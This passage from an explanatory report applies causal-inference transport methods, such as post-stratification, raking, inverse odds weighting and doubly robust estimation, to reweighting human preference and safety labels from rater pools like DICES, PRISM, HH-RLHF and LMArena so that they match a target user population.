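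The registry group also includes women who had no chemotherapy, whereas every woman in the trial had agreed to have it. Doctors may have decided against chemotherapy for reasons that the eight traits don't capture. The team also couldn't adjust for the year of treatment, because the trial had stopped enrolling eight years before the first registry patient's diagnosis. If improvements in care since the trial changed how the two treatments compare, both estimates for the registry could be wrong.

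## Do rating data satisfy those conditions?

In rating data, the rater corresponds to the patient, the item to the treatment and the label to the outcome. Y_a is then the label a person would give item a, whether or not they ever see it, and E(Y_a | S=0) is the average label item a would get if everyone in the target population judged it.

Rating projects have one advantage over drug trials, because a rater can judge hundreds of items while a patient usually gets one treatment. In the smaller DICES set, every rater judged every conversation, so differences between the conversations' ratings can't come from differences in who rated them. But a trial compares two or three treatments, while a preference dataset can contain tens of thousands of comparisons, many labelled by only one person each. Developers also want to predict labels for texts that no rater has seen.

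### A selection diagram for a rater pool

The diagram needs at least five nodes: a person's traits, recruitment into the pool, the item shown, the instructions and the label. Arrows run to the label from the traits, the item and the instructions. Another arrow runs from traits to recruitment, because someone who speaks English and has free afternoons is more likely to become a rater. If raters write their own prompts, an arrow also runs from traits to the item.

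Pearl and Bareinboim use square nodes for differences that arise naturally, such as the ages of people in two cities. They treat differences that researchers create by sampling as a separate problem, called sampling selection bias. A rater pool can have both. If recruitment depends only on recorded traits, it just changes the mix of those traits, and the formula from the Los Angeles example still works:

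P*(label | do(item)) = Σ P(label | do(item), traits) × P*(traits)

Here do(item) means that the developer decides who sees the item, and the star marks the target population. The formula does not hold for InstructGPT's contractors, because OpenAI's screening test favoured candidates who agreed with its researchers. Two candidates of the same age and education could therefore have different chances of being hired if they labelled items differently.

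The square nodes show what else could differ between raters and users.

| Square node points to | Example | What it means for the transfer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traits | Users are older than raters | Adjust for age |
| Item | Raters see more provocative prompts | No change for one fixed item, but averages over items change |
| Instructions | Raters follow a rubric, users follow their own opinion | Collect labels under the users' standard, or argue that the rubric makes no difference |
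| Label | People with the same traits judge the same item differently | The pool's labels can't give the answer alone |

Leaving out the last square node is a strong assumption because it requires both exchangeability and external consistency. It fails if unrecorded traits differ between raters and users, or if people judge differently when they are paid.

### Which texts people rate

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out the mapping formally. For a prompt x with responses y and y′, they write L(x; y, y′) for the label a person would give, with 1 meaning that the person would choose y. They make three assumptions. *Consistency* means that people who see these texts give that label. *Unconfoundedness* means that which texts people see is unrelated to the labels they would give. *Positivity* means that every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing. Together these give

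E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X=x, Y=y, Y′=y′]

so the average label from the people who happened to see the texts equals the average if everyone in the same population had seen them.

Positivity can't hold for whole texts, because any dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts and responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that labels depend on a limited set of features, such as topic, length and accuracy, and that every combination of features can occur. They tested the effect of correlated features using artificial labels based one quarter on a response's truthfulness and three quarters on how well it followed instructions. When the two qualities were uncorrelated in the training data, the reward model was right on 64.5% of new pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. When the correlation was 0.9, it was right on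 57.8%. Accuracy on pairs like those in training fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so testing on those pairs alone would have missed most of the loss.

Unconfoundedness fails in the example of medical experts and untrained users. Experts ask more niche questions, which produce answers full of jargon, and experts also like such answers more. Suppose 80% of experts and 30% of other users would prefer a technical answer to a plain one, and experts write 90% of the niche questions. Among the people who rate answers to niche questions, 75% will choose the technical answer. If experts are 10% of all users, only 35% of all users would choose it. A developer can correct for this by estimating the label separately for experts and others, but only if the dataset records expertise and includes untrained users who rated technical answers.

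HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic, has an extreme version of this problem. Its raters judged helpfulness on ordinary requests and harmlessness on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, so the type of prompt always matches the rater's aim. Siththaranjan and colleagues added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as helpfulness labels for responses to the provoking prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these to build training sets of 30,000 comparisons, varying how often the prompt type matched the rater's aim from 50% to 100% across the sets. They trained three designs of reward model on each set and gave every model the rater's aim as an input.

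| Training examples that match | Accuracy on matched test items | Accuracy on mismatched test items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 60.9–66.3% | 60.0–63.7% |
| 90% | 64.2–68.4% | 55.9–58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1–68.4% | 53.5–54.9% |

Better modelling helped only when the training data included some mismatched examples. Without any, all three designs did little better than chance on mismatched items. The most elaborate design, which was built to remove anything that revealed the rater's aim from its internal representation, did worst, at 53.5%. With about 3,000 mismatched examples, the same design reached 58.9% and was the best of the three.

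The labels on the mismatched items were synthetic, so the experiment doesn't show how well the models would predict real people's judgements of those items. It also tests transfer between kinds of text and between aims, not between populations. E[L(x; y, y′)] is an average over only the population that supplies the labels. Even if all three assumptions hold, a developer learns how this pool would judge other texts, and still needs exchangeability to learn how the users would judge them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar would ideally assign texts at random across a representative population, which would remove the need to transfer labels from one population to another.

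### Rating answers to one's own prompts

In HUMAINE, PRISM and the public comparison site LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), people rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves, so changing the mix of raters also changes the mix of prompts. If a developer gives PRISM's older participants more weight to match an older user population, conversations about elections and travel also get more weight, because older participants started them more often. That is appropriate for estimating how satisfied users would be with their own conversations, provided that older users ask about the same things as older participants. It is misleading for estimating how users would judge a fixed set of items. Model rankings by group, such as HUMAINE's rankings by age, have the same problem.

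A rater's choices can also determine which items they see later. In PRISM, four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant's favourite supplied both responses in every later turn. Someone who dislikes refusals will tend to choose a model that rarely refuses, and will then see fewer refusals. Comparisons between groups are therefore more reliable when they use opening turns rather than whole conversations.

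Demographic groups in PRISM overlap more than their differences in topic suggest. Kirk and colleagues divided the opening prompts into small neighbourhoods of similar text, and 84% of these neighbourhoods were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would have made them. A developer can therefore often compare people from different backgrounds on similar questions, though not on the same responses.

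### Two datasets that disagree about refusals

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for the features that predict which response people choose. They trained a network called a sparse autoencoder to break the differences between paired responses into a few recognisable features. They then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

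In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 percentage points, while on LMArena, refusing a request lowered it by 31 points. When Movva and colleagues read the LMArena examples with the strongest signs of refusal, they found that one model had typically refused a toxic request, the other had often produced unsafe content, and voters had overwhelmingly chosen the unsafe response.

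LMArena's visitors may be more permissive people than Anthropic's crowdworkers, but the two groups were also doing different jobs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that crowdworkers in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF tried to elicit harmful responses and then chose the *more harmful* of two. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) used the same kind of choice to train a preference model that gives the more harmful response a lower score. The preference for refusing therefore comes from reversing the raters' choices. A crowdworker who personally liked the reckless answer would still have marked it as more harmful, and Anthropic would have counted that in favour of the refusal.

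The items also differed. Many LMArena visitors presumably wanted what they asked for, so a refusal didn't help them, while the crowdworkers were looking for bad behaviour. The responses came from different models. Anthropic also dropped comparisons in which the rater expressed only the weakest available preference, which probably made its raters look more decisive.

In the diagram, square nodes point to traits, items and instructions all at once, so we can't tell from two datasets how much each contributes to the difference in labels. Anthropic might have obtained much the same labels if it had hired LMArena's visitors and given them the crowdworkers' instructions. We couldn't find out by weighting the visitors by age or country. Kirk and colleagues had a similar problem when OpenAI's models ranked much lower in PRISM than on LMArena. They suggest differences in prompts, people and incentives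 as possible reasons.

Even within one dataset, a label can be weaker evidence of a rater's values than it seems. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts.

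The refusal votes affect training. A reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on LMArena data scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. Reversing up to 1,000 of the votes against refusals raised the score to 46.2% without harming the model's other abilities. This may be a sensible fix, but it replaces the voters' judgement with the developer's, so it doesn't estimate what any wider population thinks.

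### People and combinations missing from the pool

Kirk and colleagues tried harder than most to find varied raters, but PRISM still leaves out large parts of the world's population. All participants were English-speaking adults who had signed up to Prolific. The team had no census-matched samples outside Britain and the United States. It instead ran 33 country studies, one for each country where Prolific had more than one eligible worker. Someone who speaks only Bengali could not take part, and nor could a 15-year-old, so weighting the ratings cannot make them represent either group.

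People who never do online tasks are missing from every pool of online workers. As with the community clinics in the earlier example, a developer has to argue that this trait makes no difference to ratings once age, education and the other recorded traits are accounted for. Alternatively, the developer can restrict the target population to people who could have taken part, an approach Colnet and colleagues describe for trials with strict eligibility rules. For PRISM, that would mean English-speaking adults who do online tasks. This makes the estimate easier to defend, but the developer can't present it as the view of all its users.

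Other gaps appear by chance as a developer combines traits. The table assumes 1,500 raters and, for simplicity, that every combination is equally common.

| Traits combined | Combinations | Raters per combination | Empty combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age (6 bands) and sex (2) | 12 | 125 | 0% |
| Adding ethnicity (5 groups) | 60 | 25 | 0% |
| Adding education (4 levels) | 240 | 6.3 | 0.2% |
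| Adding politics (3 groups) | 720 | 2.1 | 12% |
| Adding region (5) | 3,600 | 0.4 | 66% |

In a real pool, some combinations are much more common than others, so even more of them are empty. If few users belong to the empty combinations, these gaps matter less than the last column suggests. A developer can also fill them by recruiting more people, which wouldn't fill the gaps left by an English-only rule.

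The problem is more severe for individual items. Rastogi and colleagues had 21 raters for each of their 30 combinations of traits, but each image received only about one rating per combination. An ordinary project with three to five labels per item will have no label from most combinations for any given item. Its developer has to rely on ratings of other items and assume that a group's leanings carry over from one item to the next. That assumption can fail, as it did with the Japanese rater's reaction to the post about a sensitive historical topic.

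The responses can lack variety too. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to hold conversations about their values. PRISM drew its responses from 21 models, and Movva and colleagues found that these responses differed mainly in tone, style and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's responses differed more in content because one model wrote four responses with deliberately different values. If both responses to every prompt express the same values, the labels can't show which values people prefer, however representative the raters are.

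### When a rater's strictness cancels out

Some raters object to almost everything and others to almost nothing. For safety labels, this general strictness has to be right on average in the pool. Suppose raters score harm on a numerical scale, and that

score = rater's strictness + item's harmfulness

If the raters are on average half a point stricter than the users, every item's average score is half a point too high. To correct this error, a developer needs data on every trait that affects strictness and differs between the two populations.

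When one rater scores two items, A and B, the strictness disappears from the difference:

(strictness + harm of A) − (strictness + harm of B) = harm of A − harm of B

A preference label benefits in the same way. If a rater's reward for each response is the rater's general generosity plus the response's quality, the Bradley-Terry formula gives

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(quality of A − quality of B)

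The rater's generosity has dropped out, so a pool of unusually harsh or generous people would give the same preference labels as the users.

Differences between the ratings of two responses are easier to transfer to a new population than average ratings, just as differences between treatments are easier to transfer than average outcomes. In one simulation by Colnet and colleagues, six traits affect the outcome, three of them also change the size of the treatment's effect, and four of the six differ between populations. Transferring the average outcome requires adjusting for all four, while transferring the difference requires adjusting only for the two that also change the effect. The other two cancel out because they affect the outcome equally under either treatment. This cancellation is even more direct for preference labels, because the same person judges both responses, whereas a trial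 compares two groups of patients.

It fails when strictness affects one response more than the other. Let k be how much a rater minds harm. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(quality of A − quality of B − k × (harm of A − harm of B))

If the two responses are equally harmful, the rater's strictness, k, does not affect the choice. But if A complies with a dangerous request and B refuses, A might be better by 2 units of quality and worse by 1 unit of harm. A rater with k = 1 would then choose A 73% of the time, and one with k = 4 would choose it 12% of the time. Strictness therefore matters most in choices between complying and refusing, which are among the most important comparisons for safety.

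Differences in taste can have the same effect. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's chance of winning by 48 points. But Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs, and preferences varied more on this feature than on any other. If such people are more common among users than in the pool, comparing two responses does not reduce the error.

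Raters can also differ in how consistently they choose the response they think is better. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes models that multiply the difference in reward by a reliability factor β for each rater. If one response's reward is higher by 1, raters choose it 73% of the time when β is 1, 62% when β is 0.5 and 88% when β is 2. Most choices go to the response with the higher reward as long as β is positive, so two groups that differ only in β will favor the same response by different margins.

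A developer also can't get the benefit by collecting ordinary yes-or-no safety labels and subtracting the percentage who call one item unsafe from the percentage for another. Suppose the probability that a rater calls an item unsafe is a sigmoid of the rater's strictness plus the item's harmfulness, and item A is 1 unit more harmful than item B. In a lenient group, 50% might call A unsafe and 27% B, a gap of 23 points. In a group 4 units stricter, the figures would be 98% and 95%, a gap of 3 points. Colnet and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with Russian roulette. The game can't kill anyone who would have died of something else during the study, so it adds fewer deaths in a sicker population. Transferring that difference to another population requires adjusting for every trait that affects the baseline risk and differs between the populations, as transferring the average outcome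 does.

Direct comparisons also measure only relative safety. Raters may all agree that A is safer than B but disagree about whether A is safe enough to send. A developer can add a "neither is safe" option to find out whether raters consider either response safe enough, but their answers depend on how strict they are.

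## How are labels reweighted or modelled to match a target population?

One conversation in DICES is simple enough to use as an example for the main methods. A person suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when they returned. Homan and colleagues report that 61 of the 104 raters called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Their percentages imply that 16 of the 23 Black raters and 9 of the 25 White raters called it unsafe, as did 36 of the other 56. According to Aroyo and colleagues, those 56 were 21 Asian, 22 Latino and 13 multiracial people.

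Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a target population would say "unsafe", and the population is 60% White, 13% Black and 27% everyone else (invented figures).

| Raters | Number | Said "unsafe" | Share of pool | Share of target | Weight per rater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 25 | 9 (36%) | 24% | 60% | 2.50 |
| Black | 23 | 16 (70%) | 22% | 13% | 0.59 |
| Everyone else | 56 | 36 (64%) | 54% | 27% | 0.50 |

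### Post-stratification

The simplest correction takes each group's average label from the pool and combines the averages in the target population's proportions:

estimate = Σ q_g × ȳ_g

Here q_g is group g's share of the target population and ȳ_g is the group's average label. For this conversation, the estimate is 0.60 × 36% + 0.13 × 69.6% + 0.27 × 64.3%, or about 48%, compared with 59% in the pool, so reweighting reverses the majority verdict.

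Weighting each rater by q_g/p_g, where q_g is the group's share of the target population and p_g is its share of the pool, gives the same result as post-stratification. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting the RCT for generalization*, show that the two methods coincide whenever the traits are categories. The developer needs to know only how large each group is in the target population.

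The method fails when a group has no raters, because that group then contributes zero to the weighted formula. If a group makes up 2% of the people a developer recruits, a pool of 104 raters will include no one from it about 12% of the time, and a set of five will include no one from it about 90% of the time.

The flip also depends on the eight unsure raters. DICES records a rater as unsure if they answered "yes" to none of the safety questions and "unsure" to at least one. In the 48% figure, these raters count as not having said "unsafe". Homan and colleagues don't report which groups the eight came from, but it is possible to check every case. If the developer drops them, the weighted share saying "unsafe" is between 51% and 58%, still a majority. If the developer keeps them, "safe" can become the most common answer only if none of the eight was White, and then it leads by about a tenth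 of a percentage point.

Sampling error is a bigger problem. The standard error of a post-stratified share is

√(Σ q_g² × ȳ_g(1 − ȳ_g) / n_g)

where n_g is the number of raters in the group. Here it is about 6 points, which gives a 95% interval from 36% to 60%. If exactly half of the target population would say "unsafe", an estimate of 48% or lower would still turn up more than a third of the time. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 25 White raters, who stand in for 60% of the population. If just one more of them had said "unsafe", the estimate would have been 50.4%.

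The *effective sample size* expresses this loss of precision as a number of people:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The sums run over raters, and w is a rater's weight. If everyone's labels are equally variable, the variance of a weighted average is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The formula follows from this result, which Chattopadhyay, Cohn and Zubizarreta (2022) use to design weights in *One-step weighting to generalize and transport treatment effect estimates*. In this example, the 104 weighted raters give about the same precision as 61 equally weighted ones. So the data don't establish that the verdict reverses, but they give good reason to doubt the pool's 59%.

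Weighting on the wrong trait, such as gender, would have barely changed the estimate. About 61% of the women and 55% of the men called the reply unsafe, and balancing the pool to half women and half men would have moved the estimate from 58.7% to 58.4%.

### Raking

A developer often knows the target population's age and education distributions but not how many people have each combination of the two. Raking needs only the separate distributions. It adjusts the weights to match one trait, then the next, and repeats until all of them match.

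An invented pool of 100 raters has 40 young graduates, 20 young non-graduates, 20 older graduates and 20 older non-graduates. The target population is 50% young and 30% graduates. Multiplying the young raters' weights by 50/60 and the older raters' by 50/40 matches the target for age but leaves graduates at 58%. Adjusting for education then lowers graduates to 30% but also lowers young raters to 45%. A second age adjustment returns young raters to 50% and raises graduates only to 30.7%, and a few more rounds remove the remaining gap.

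Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, offers a worked case for a population that matters here, American adults who use AI assistants. Zou surveyed 1,999 of them through Prolific. Matching them to census figures for all adults would have been a mistake, because it would have pulled the sample towards the profile of people who don't use AI. Zou instead estimated how many users there are of each kind:

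users of a given age and education = adults of that age and education × share of them who use AI

The first factor came from the Census Bureau. For the second, Zou again used raking to combine the Pew Research Center's rates of AI use by age with its rates by education. An outside developer could build a similar target without any data from the AI companies.

Raking Zou's sample to match age and education left it with an effective size of about 1,800. Adding industry of employment reduced that to about 1,300. Even after raking, the estimates describe only users who take surveys on Prolific, unless those users resemble others of the same age, education and industry.

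Raking can match the total for each trait and still leave the pool with the wrong mix of trait combinations. Suppose half the target population are women and half are over 40, with the two traits unrelated. A pool in which all the women are under 40 and all the men are over 40 can match both totals exactly, so raking changes nothing, yet the pool contains no older women. Raking gives the right average if each trait adds a fixed amount to the label regardless of the person's other traits. Homan and colleagues found opposite gender patterns among East Asian and South Asian raters, which suggests that this won't always hold. When it doesn't, the developer has to match the combinations too, which requires knowing how common they are in the target population.

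### Inverse odds weighting

With many traits, or traits such as exact age that don't come in categories, a developer can estimate the weights with a model. Ling, Jreich and colleagues (2022), in *Transporting observational study results to a target population of interest*, set out the steps for a comparison of two breast cancer treatments. Applied to labels, they are:

1. Put the raters and a sample of target members into one dataset, with S = 1 for raters and S = 0 for target members.
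2. Fit a model, usually logistic regression, that predicts S from the recorded traits W.
3. Give each rater the weight Pr(S=0 | W) / Pr(S=1 | W).
4. Check that the weighted raters resemble the target sample on each trait.
5. Average the raters' labels with these weights, dividing by the sum of the weights.

The weight is the odds that a person with those traits comes from the target sample. If the developer adds 1,000 target members to the 104 DICES raters, the odds are 600/25 = 24 for White people, 130/23 = 5.7 for Black people and 270/56 = 4.8 for everyone else. These odds are about 9.6 times the weights in the table, but that constant cancels in the last step, so the estimate is again 48%. It is easy to invert the odds by mistake, as Ling and colleagues do in their prose, though their formula is right.

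Researchers weighted 752 patients to resemble 3,109 patients at an earlier stage of treatment. After weighting, the two groups were closely balanced on nearly every trait. The estimated hazard ratio barely changed, from 1.11 to 1.12, but its 95% interval widened from 0.93–1.32 to 0.90–1.39.

This method usually requires the traits of individual members of the target population, which published totals don't provide. It also depends on the model for S being correct, and where raters are scarce, small errors in that model can change the weights a lot. A rater whose estimated probability of being in the pool is 2% gets a weight of 49, but an estimate of 1% would give the same rater a weight of 99, about twice the influence.

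Raters can also drop out after recruitment. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) adapts these estimators to human ratings of AI outputs and divides each weight by the probability that a rater of that kind completes an item of that kind. This could matter for a dataset like DICES, whose quality checks removed 6 of the 29 Black raters and 5 of the 30 White raters but none of the 22 Latino raters. Weighting the remaining raters by ethnicity corrects for these removals only if the removed raters, when paying attention, would have labelled like those who stayed.

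### Outcome models and partial pooling

Instead of changing how much each rater counts, a developer can model the labels themselves. The model m(W) predicts the average label of people with traits W, and the estimate is its average over N members of the target population:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ m(W_i)

Epidemiologists call this standardisation, or the g-formula. A model with only a separate average for each of the three ethnic groups reproduces the 48%. More detailed models need either individual records from the target population or a count of the people with each combination of traits.

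An outcome model can use all the raters to estimate each effect, so it works better than weighting when some combinations of rater characteristics are rare. But it also produces estimates for people unlike anyone in the pool. If the raters are all between 20 and 60, a straight line fitted to their labels gives an estimate for 80-year-olds that can't be checked against the data. With weighting, the developer can at least see from the large weights that the pool contains few such people.

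*Multilevel regression and post-stratification* is an outcome model that handles small groups by *partial pooling*, which pulls each group's average towards the overall average, more strongly for groups with few raters. *Know your population and know your model* (2019) presents the method as a way to generalise findings beyond the people observed, and Petrova and colleagues used a version of it for HUMAINE's overall ranking.

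Partial pooling moves the White raters' 36% toward the overall share, by an amount that depends on how much groups usually differ. If a group's share on a conversation typically differs from the overall share by about 10 points, 25 people are weak evidence for a 23-point gap. The White figure would then move about halfway back, to 47%, and the population estimate would rise to 53%. If the typical difference is 20 points, the White figure would be 40% and the population estimate almost exactly 50%, so the verdict no longer flips under either assumption.

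The developer can estimate the typical difference from the 349 other conversations that the same people rated. But if this conversation's subject makes the difference unusually large, a model that treats the conversation as typical would underestimate the difference. About 22% of the conversations in the set concern race, so a better model could estimate the typical difference from those separately.

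Homan and colleagues describe a term that would let the effect of race vary freely between conversations, but they left it out of their published models. A developer who wants estimates for single items would have to add it.

### Doubly robust estimates

Weighting relies on a model of who is in the pool, and outcome modelling relies on a model of how people label. A doubly robust estimator combines the two:

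estimate = average of m(W) over the target population + weighted average of (label − m(W)) over the pool

The second term uses the raters' actual labels to correct the outcome model's errors.

Suppose the developer's outcome model ignores ethnicity and predicts 58.7% for everybody, so the first term is 58.7%. White raters average 22.7 points below that prediction, Black raters 10.9 points above it and the others 5.6 points above it. Weighted to the target population, these errors average −10.7 points, so the estimate is 48%. Suppose instead that the outcome model has the three group averages right but the developer forgets to weight the errors. The first term is already 48%, and the errors average zero within each group, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate.

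*Data integration in causal inference* (Shi, Pan and Miao, 2022) gives the general result that, in large samples, the estimate is right if either model is right. It can still be wrong if both models are wrong, or if raters and users differ in ways nobody recorded.

Guerdan and colleagues prompt a language model to rate each output as a person with given traits would, then add these "persona ratings" to the outcome model as another predictor of the human labels. The method can tolerate biased persona ratings because the correction term compares the outcome model's predictions with real raters' labels. Guerdan and colleagues also split the data into parts and correct each part with models fitted to the others, so that the models don't look accurate merely because they have memorised the data. The traits W include features of the text as well as of the rater, so the same calculation can adjust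 for a rater pool that saw more provocative material than users do.

### Trimming weights and choosing traits

Large weights reduce bias but make the estimate less precise. Trimming caps the weights, which makes the estimate more precise but moves it back towards the unrepresentative pool. The table shows how trimming would affect the lynching example. Its fourth column combines the standard error with the bias that trimming introduces, assuming that each group's observed share is its true share in the target population.

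| Maximum weight | Share saying "unsafe" | Standard error (points) | Typical error including bias (points) | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 (no trimming) | 48.0% | 6.1 | 6.1 | 61 |
| 2 | 49.6% | 5.8 | 6.0 | 69 |
| 1.5 | 51.8% | 5.3 | 6.5 | 80 |
| 1 for everyone (no weighting) | 58.7% | 4.7 | 11.6 | 104 |

Light trimming is roughly neutral here, and heavier trimming does harm. Trimming would help more in a pool where a few people had weights of 20 or 50. But the maximum weight chosen can change the verdict, as it does between the second and third rows, so a developer should set the maximum before looking at the labels.

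Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoid extreme weights from the start by finding the least variable set of weights that brings each trait's average among the raters within a chosen tolerance of the target population's average. A wider tolerance reduces variance but allows more bias. Like raking, this method uses summary statistics from the target population. If the raters and the target population overlap very little, the developer may have to narrow the target population instead. *Causal inference methods for combining randomized trials and observational studies* (Colnet, Mayer and colleagues, 2020) suggests this for trials.

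Choosing traits involves the same trade-off, since each extra trait makes exchangeability more plausible but reduces overlap. The 104 DICES raters average 35 per group when divided into three ethnic groups, but only 3.5 when divided by five ethnic categories, three age bands and gender.

Adjusting for some traits reduces precision without reducing bias. Colnet and colleagues (2024) proved for treatment effects that adjusting for a trait increases the variance if the trait differs between the populations but doesn't influence the effect. The same logic applies to labels. Suppose 80% of the DICES raters had used a laptop and 20% a phone, compared with an even split among users, and that device was unrelated to ethnicity or to how anyone judged. Weighting for device as well would leave the estimate unchanged on average, but the effective sample size would drop from 61 to 39 and the standard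 error would rise from 6.1 to 7.7 points. A trait that predicts labels but is equally common in both populations is worth including, because adjusting for it removes chance imbalances. A developer should therefore choose traits because they predict the labels, not simply because raters and users differ on them.

### Weights in a training loss

The methods so far estimate a number, such as a share. To train on the weighted population instead, a developer multiplies each label's term in the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For a reward model the weighted loss is

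loss = −Σ w_i × ln sigmoid(r(y_i) − r(y′_i))

where y_i is the response that the rater chose in comparison i, y′_i is the one they rejected, and w_i is the rater's weight. With all the weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. DPO uses the same expression but replaces each score r(y) with

τ × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to the response and π₀(y) is the probability under the starting model.

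If the 104 DICES raters had split over two responses as they did over "unsafe", an unweighted reward model would score the first response 0.35 higher than the second. With the weights, it would score the second 0.08 higher. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) copies labels, which has the same effect as weighting them. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses quotas to draw representative panels or to set the weights.

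The weights in the table balance the mix of raters, but the loss sums over labels, so a rater who supplied 500 comparisons has ten times the influence of an equally weighted rater who supplied 50. If everyone in the target population should count equally, the developer also has to divide each rater's weight by the number of labels they gave.

Developers already weight training examples for other reasons, and those weights can make the data less representative. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights preference data because it is noisy and comes from mixed sources. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) multiplies each DPO term by how strongly the reliable annotators agree, which reduces the influence of controversial comparisons. The make-up of the rater pool matters most for those comparisons, so a developer who combined this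 scheme with population weights would lose much of the correction.

Even with population weights, DPO ranks responses by Borda count rather than mean reward. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. DPO ranks the medium summary first, although it has the lowest mean reward.

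### Items that few raters see

Weights calculated to balance a whole rater pool do not balance the few raters who labelled a particular item. Every rater in the smaller DICES set judged every conversation, so the same weights work for all 350. If each conversation had gone to five of the 104 raters at random, about a quarter of the conversations would have had no White rater, and no weight could have given White people their 60% share. With one White rater among the five, the weighted White share would be about 54%, and with two it would be about 76%. These errors tend to cancel in an average over many conversations, but they remain in the verdict on each one.

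When each item has only one label, as with most of InstructGPT's comparisons, weighting can't change an item's result, because the weighted average of one label is that label. Weights in a training loss can then have an effect only through what the model learns across similar items. For example, if older raters prefer plain answers, giving their comparisons more weight will raise the reward model's scores for plain answers in general. The weights have less effect on a model flexible enough to fit every comparison separately, because it can fit one rater's labels with less loss of fit to another's.

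To get a balanced estimate for an item, a developer can use quotas to assign raters so that enough people from every group label it, but this requires more labels per item. Alternatively, an outcome model can predict a missing group's labels from that group's labels on other items, provided that the group's rating tendencies are similar across items.

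## What happened when corrections were tried on AI training data?

Reweighting the raters of one DICES conversation changes an estimate, but an AI system trained on reweighted labels may not suit the target population better, because a model learns from thousands of labels at once and may not reflect the correction. To test this, researchers have to train one model with the correction and one without, then compare both with what the target population thinks. Several teams have trained such models, but most had no labels from the target population to compare them with.

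### Copying labels from under-represented raters

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried a simple form of weighting in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. They scaled up the post-stratification weights, rounded them to whole numbers and put that many copies of each label in the training data. In the lynching example, each White rater's label would appear five times and everyone else's once. The share saying "unsafe" would be 47.5%, compared with 48.0% under exact weights, so rounding makes little difference in this example.

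Eckman and colleagues started with 3,000 tweets, each labelled by 15 people for offensive language and hate speech. For each tweet, they used 12 of the 15 labels to calculate the share of annotators who called it offensive. They then invented a population split equally between two types of people. Type A is less likely than the original annotators to call any tweet offensive, and type B is more likely by the same amount. They varied this amount from 5 to 30 percentage points and drew simulated labels at random from the resulting probabilities.

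| Training data | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Skewed | 6 | 3 |
| More skewed | 9 | 3 |
| Corrected | 6 | 3, each used twice |

The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on each version of the data to classify tweets, and averaged the results of five training runs.

With a shift of 30 points, the 6-to-3 pool understates the share who would call a tweet offensive by about 10 points, and the 9-to-3 pool by about 15, except where a probability reaches 0 or 1. The models learned this error, and their average predicted probability moved further from the average share in the original labels as the shift grew. Doubling the type B labels fixed this almost completely, and the corrected model was about as well calibrated as the one trained on representative data. The F1 score, which measures the accuracy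 of yes-or-no predictions, hardly differed among the four models. This fits the earlier calculation that a skewed pool distorts probabilities but leaves most majority verdicts unchanged.

The published calibration measure compares averages over all test tweets, so a model that was 20 points too high on half of them and 20 points too low on the rest would get a perfect score. An earlier version of the paper measured the error tweet by tweet and reported the same pattern, so canceling errors probably don't explain the success.

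The correction did not clearly help with hate speech, which appeared in only about 17% of the labels. For shifts of 10 to 20 points, even the model trained on representative data was worse calibrated than the others. Eckman and colleagues suspect that the rarity of hate speech and the design of the simulation caused this, and a small example supports them. If 5% of the original annotators called a tweet hateful and the shift is 20 points, type A's probability of calling it hateful can fall only to 0%, while type B's rises to 25%. A balanced pool then calls the tweet hateful 12.5% of the time and the skewed 6-to-3 pool 8.3% of the time, so the skewed pool looks better when measured against the original 5%.

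In an analysis limited to tweets that 40–60% of the original annotators had flagged, no probability could reach 0 or 1. The corrected and representative models were better calibrated on these tweets than the skewed ones, for both offensive language and hate speech. The make-up of the annotator pool also matters most for contested tweets, though only 267 tweets were in this range for offensive language and 360 for hate speech.

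The experiment shows that a classifier can learn a correction built into its training labels, but not that the correction would be right for real raters, because the simulated people differed only by type. Type B raters labelled exactly like type B members of the population, so exchangeability held by construction. Every tweet also had three type B labels, so overlap held for each item.

Suppose instead that type B people are 20 points more likely than average to call a tweet offensive, but type B annotators are only 10 points more likely. The 6-to-3 pool's estimate would be 10 points too low before the correction and still 5 points too low after it. Copying labels also adds no information, so the corrected data contain 12 labels per tweet but have an effective sample size of 8.

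### Choosing raters by lottery

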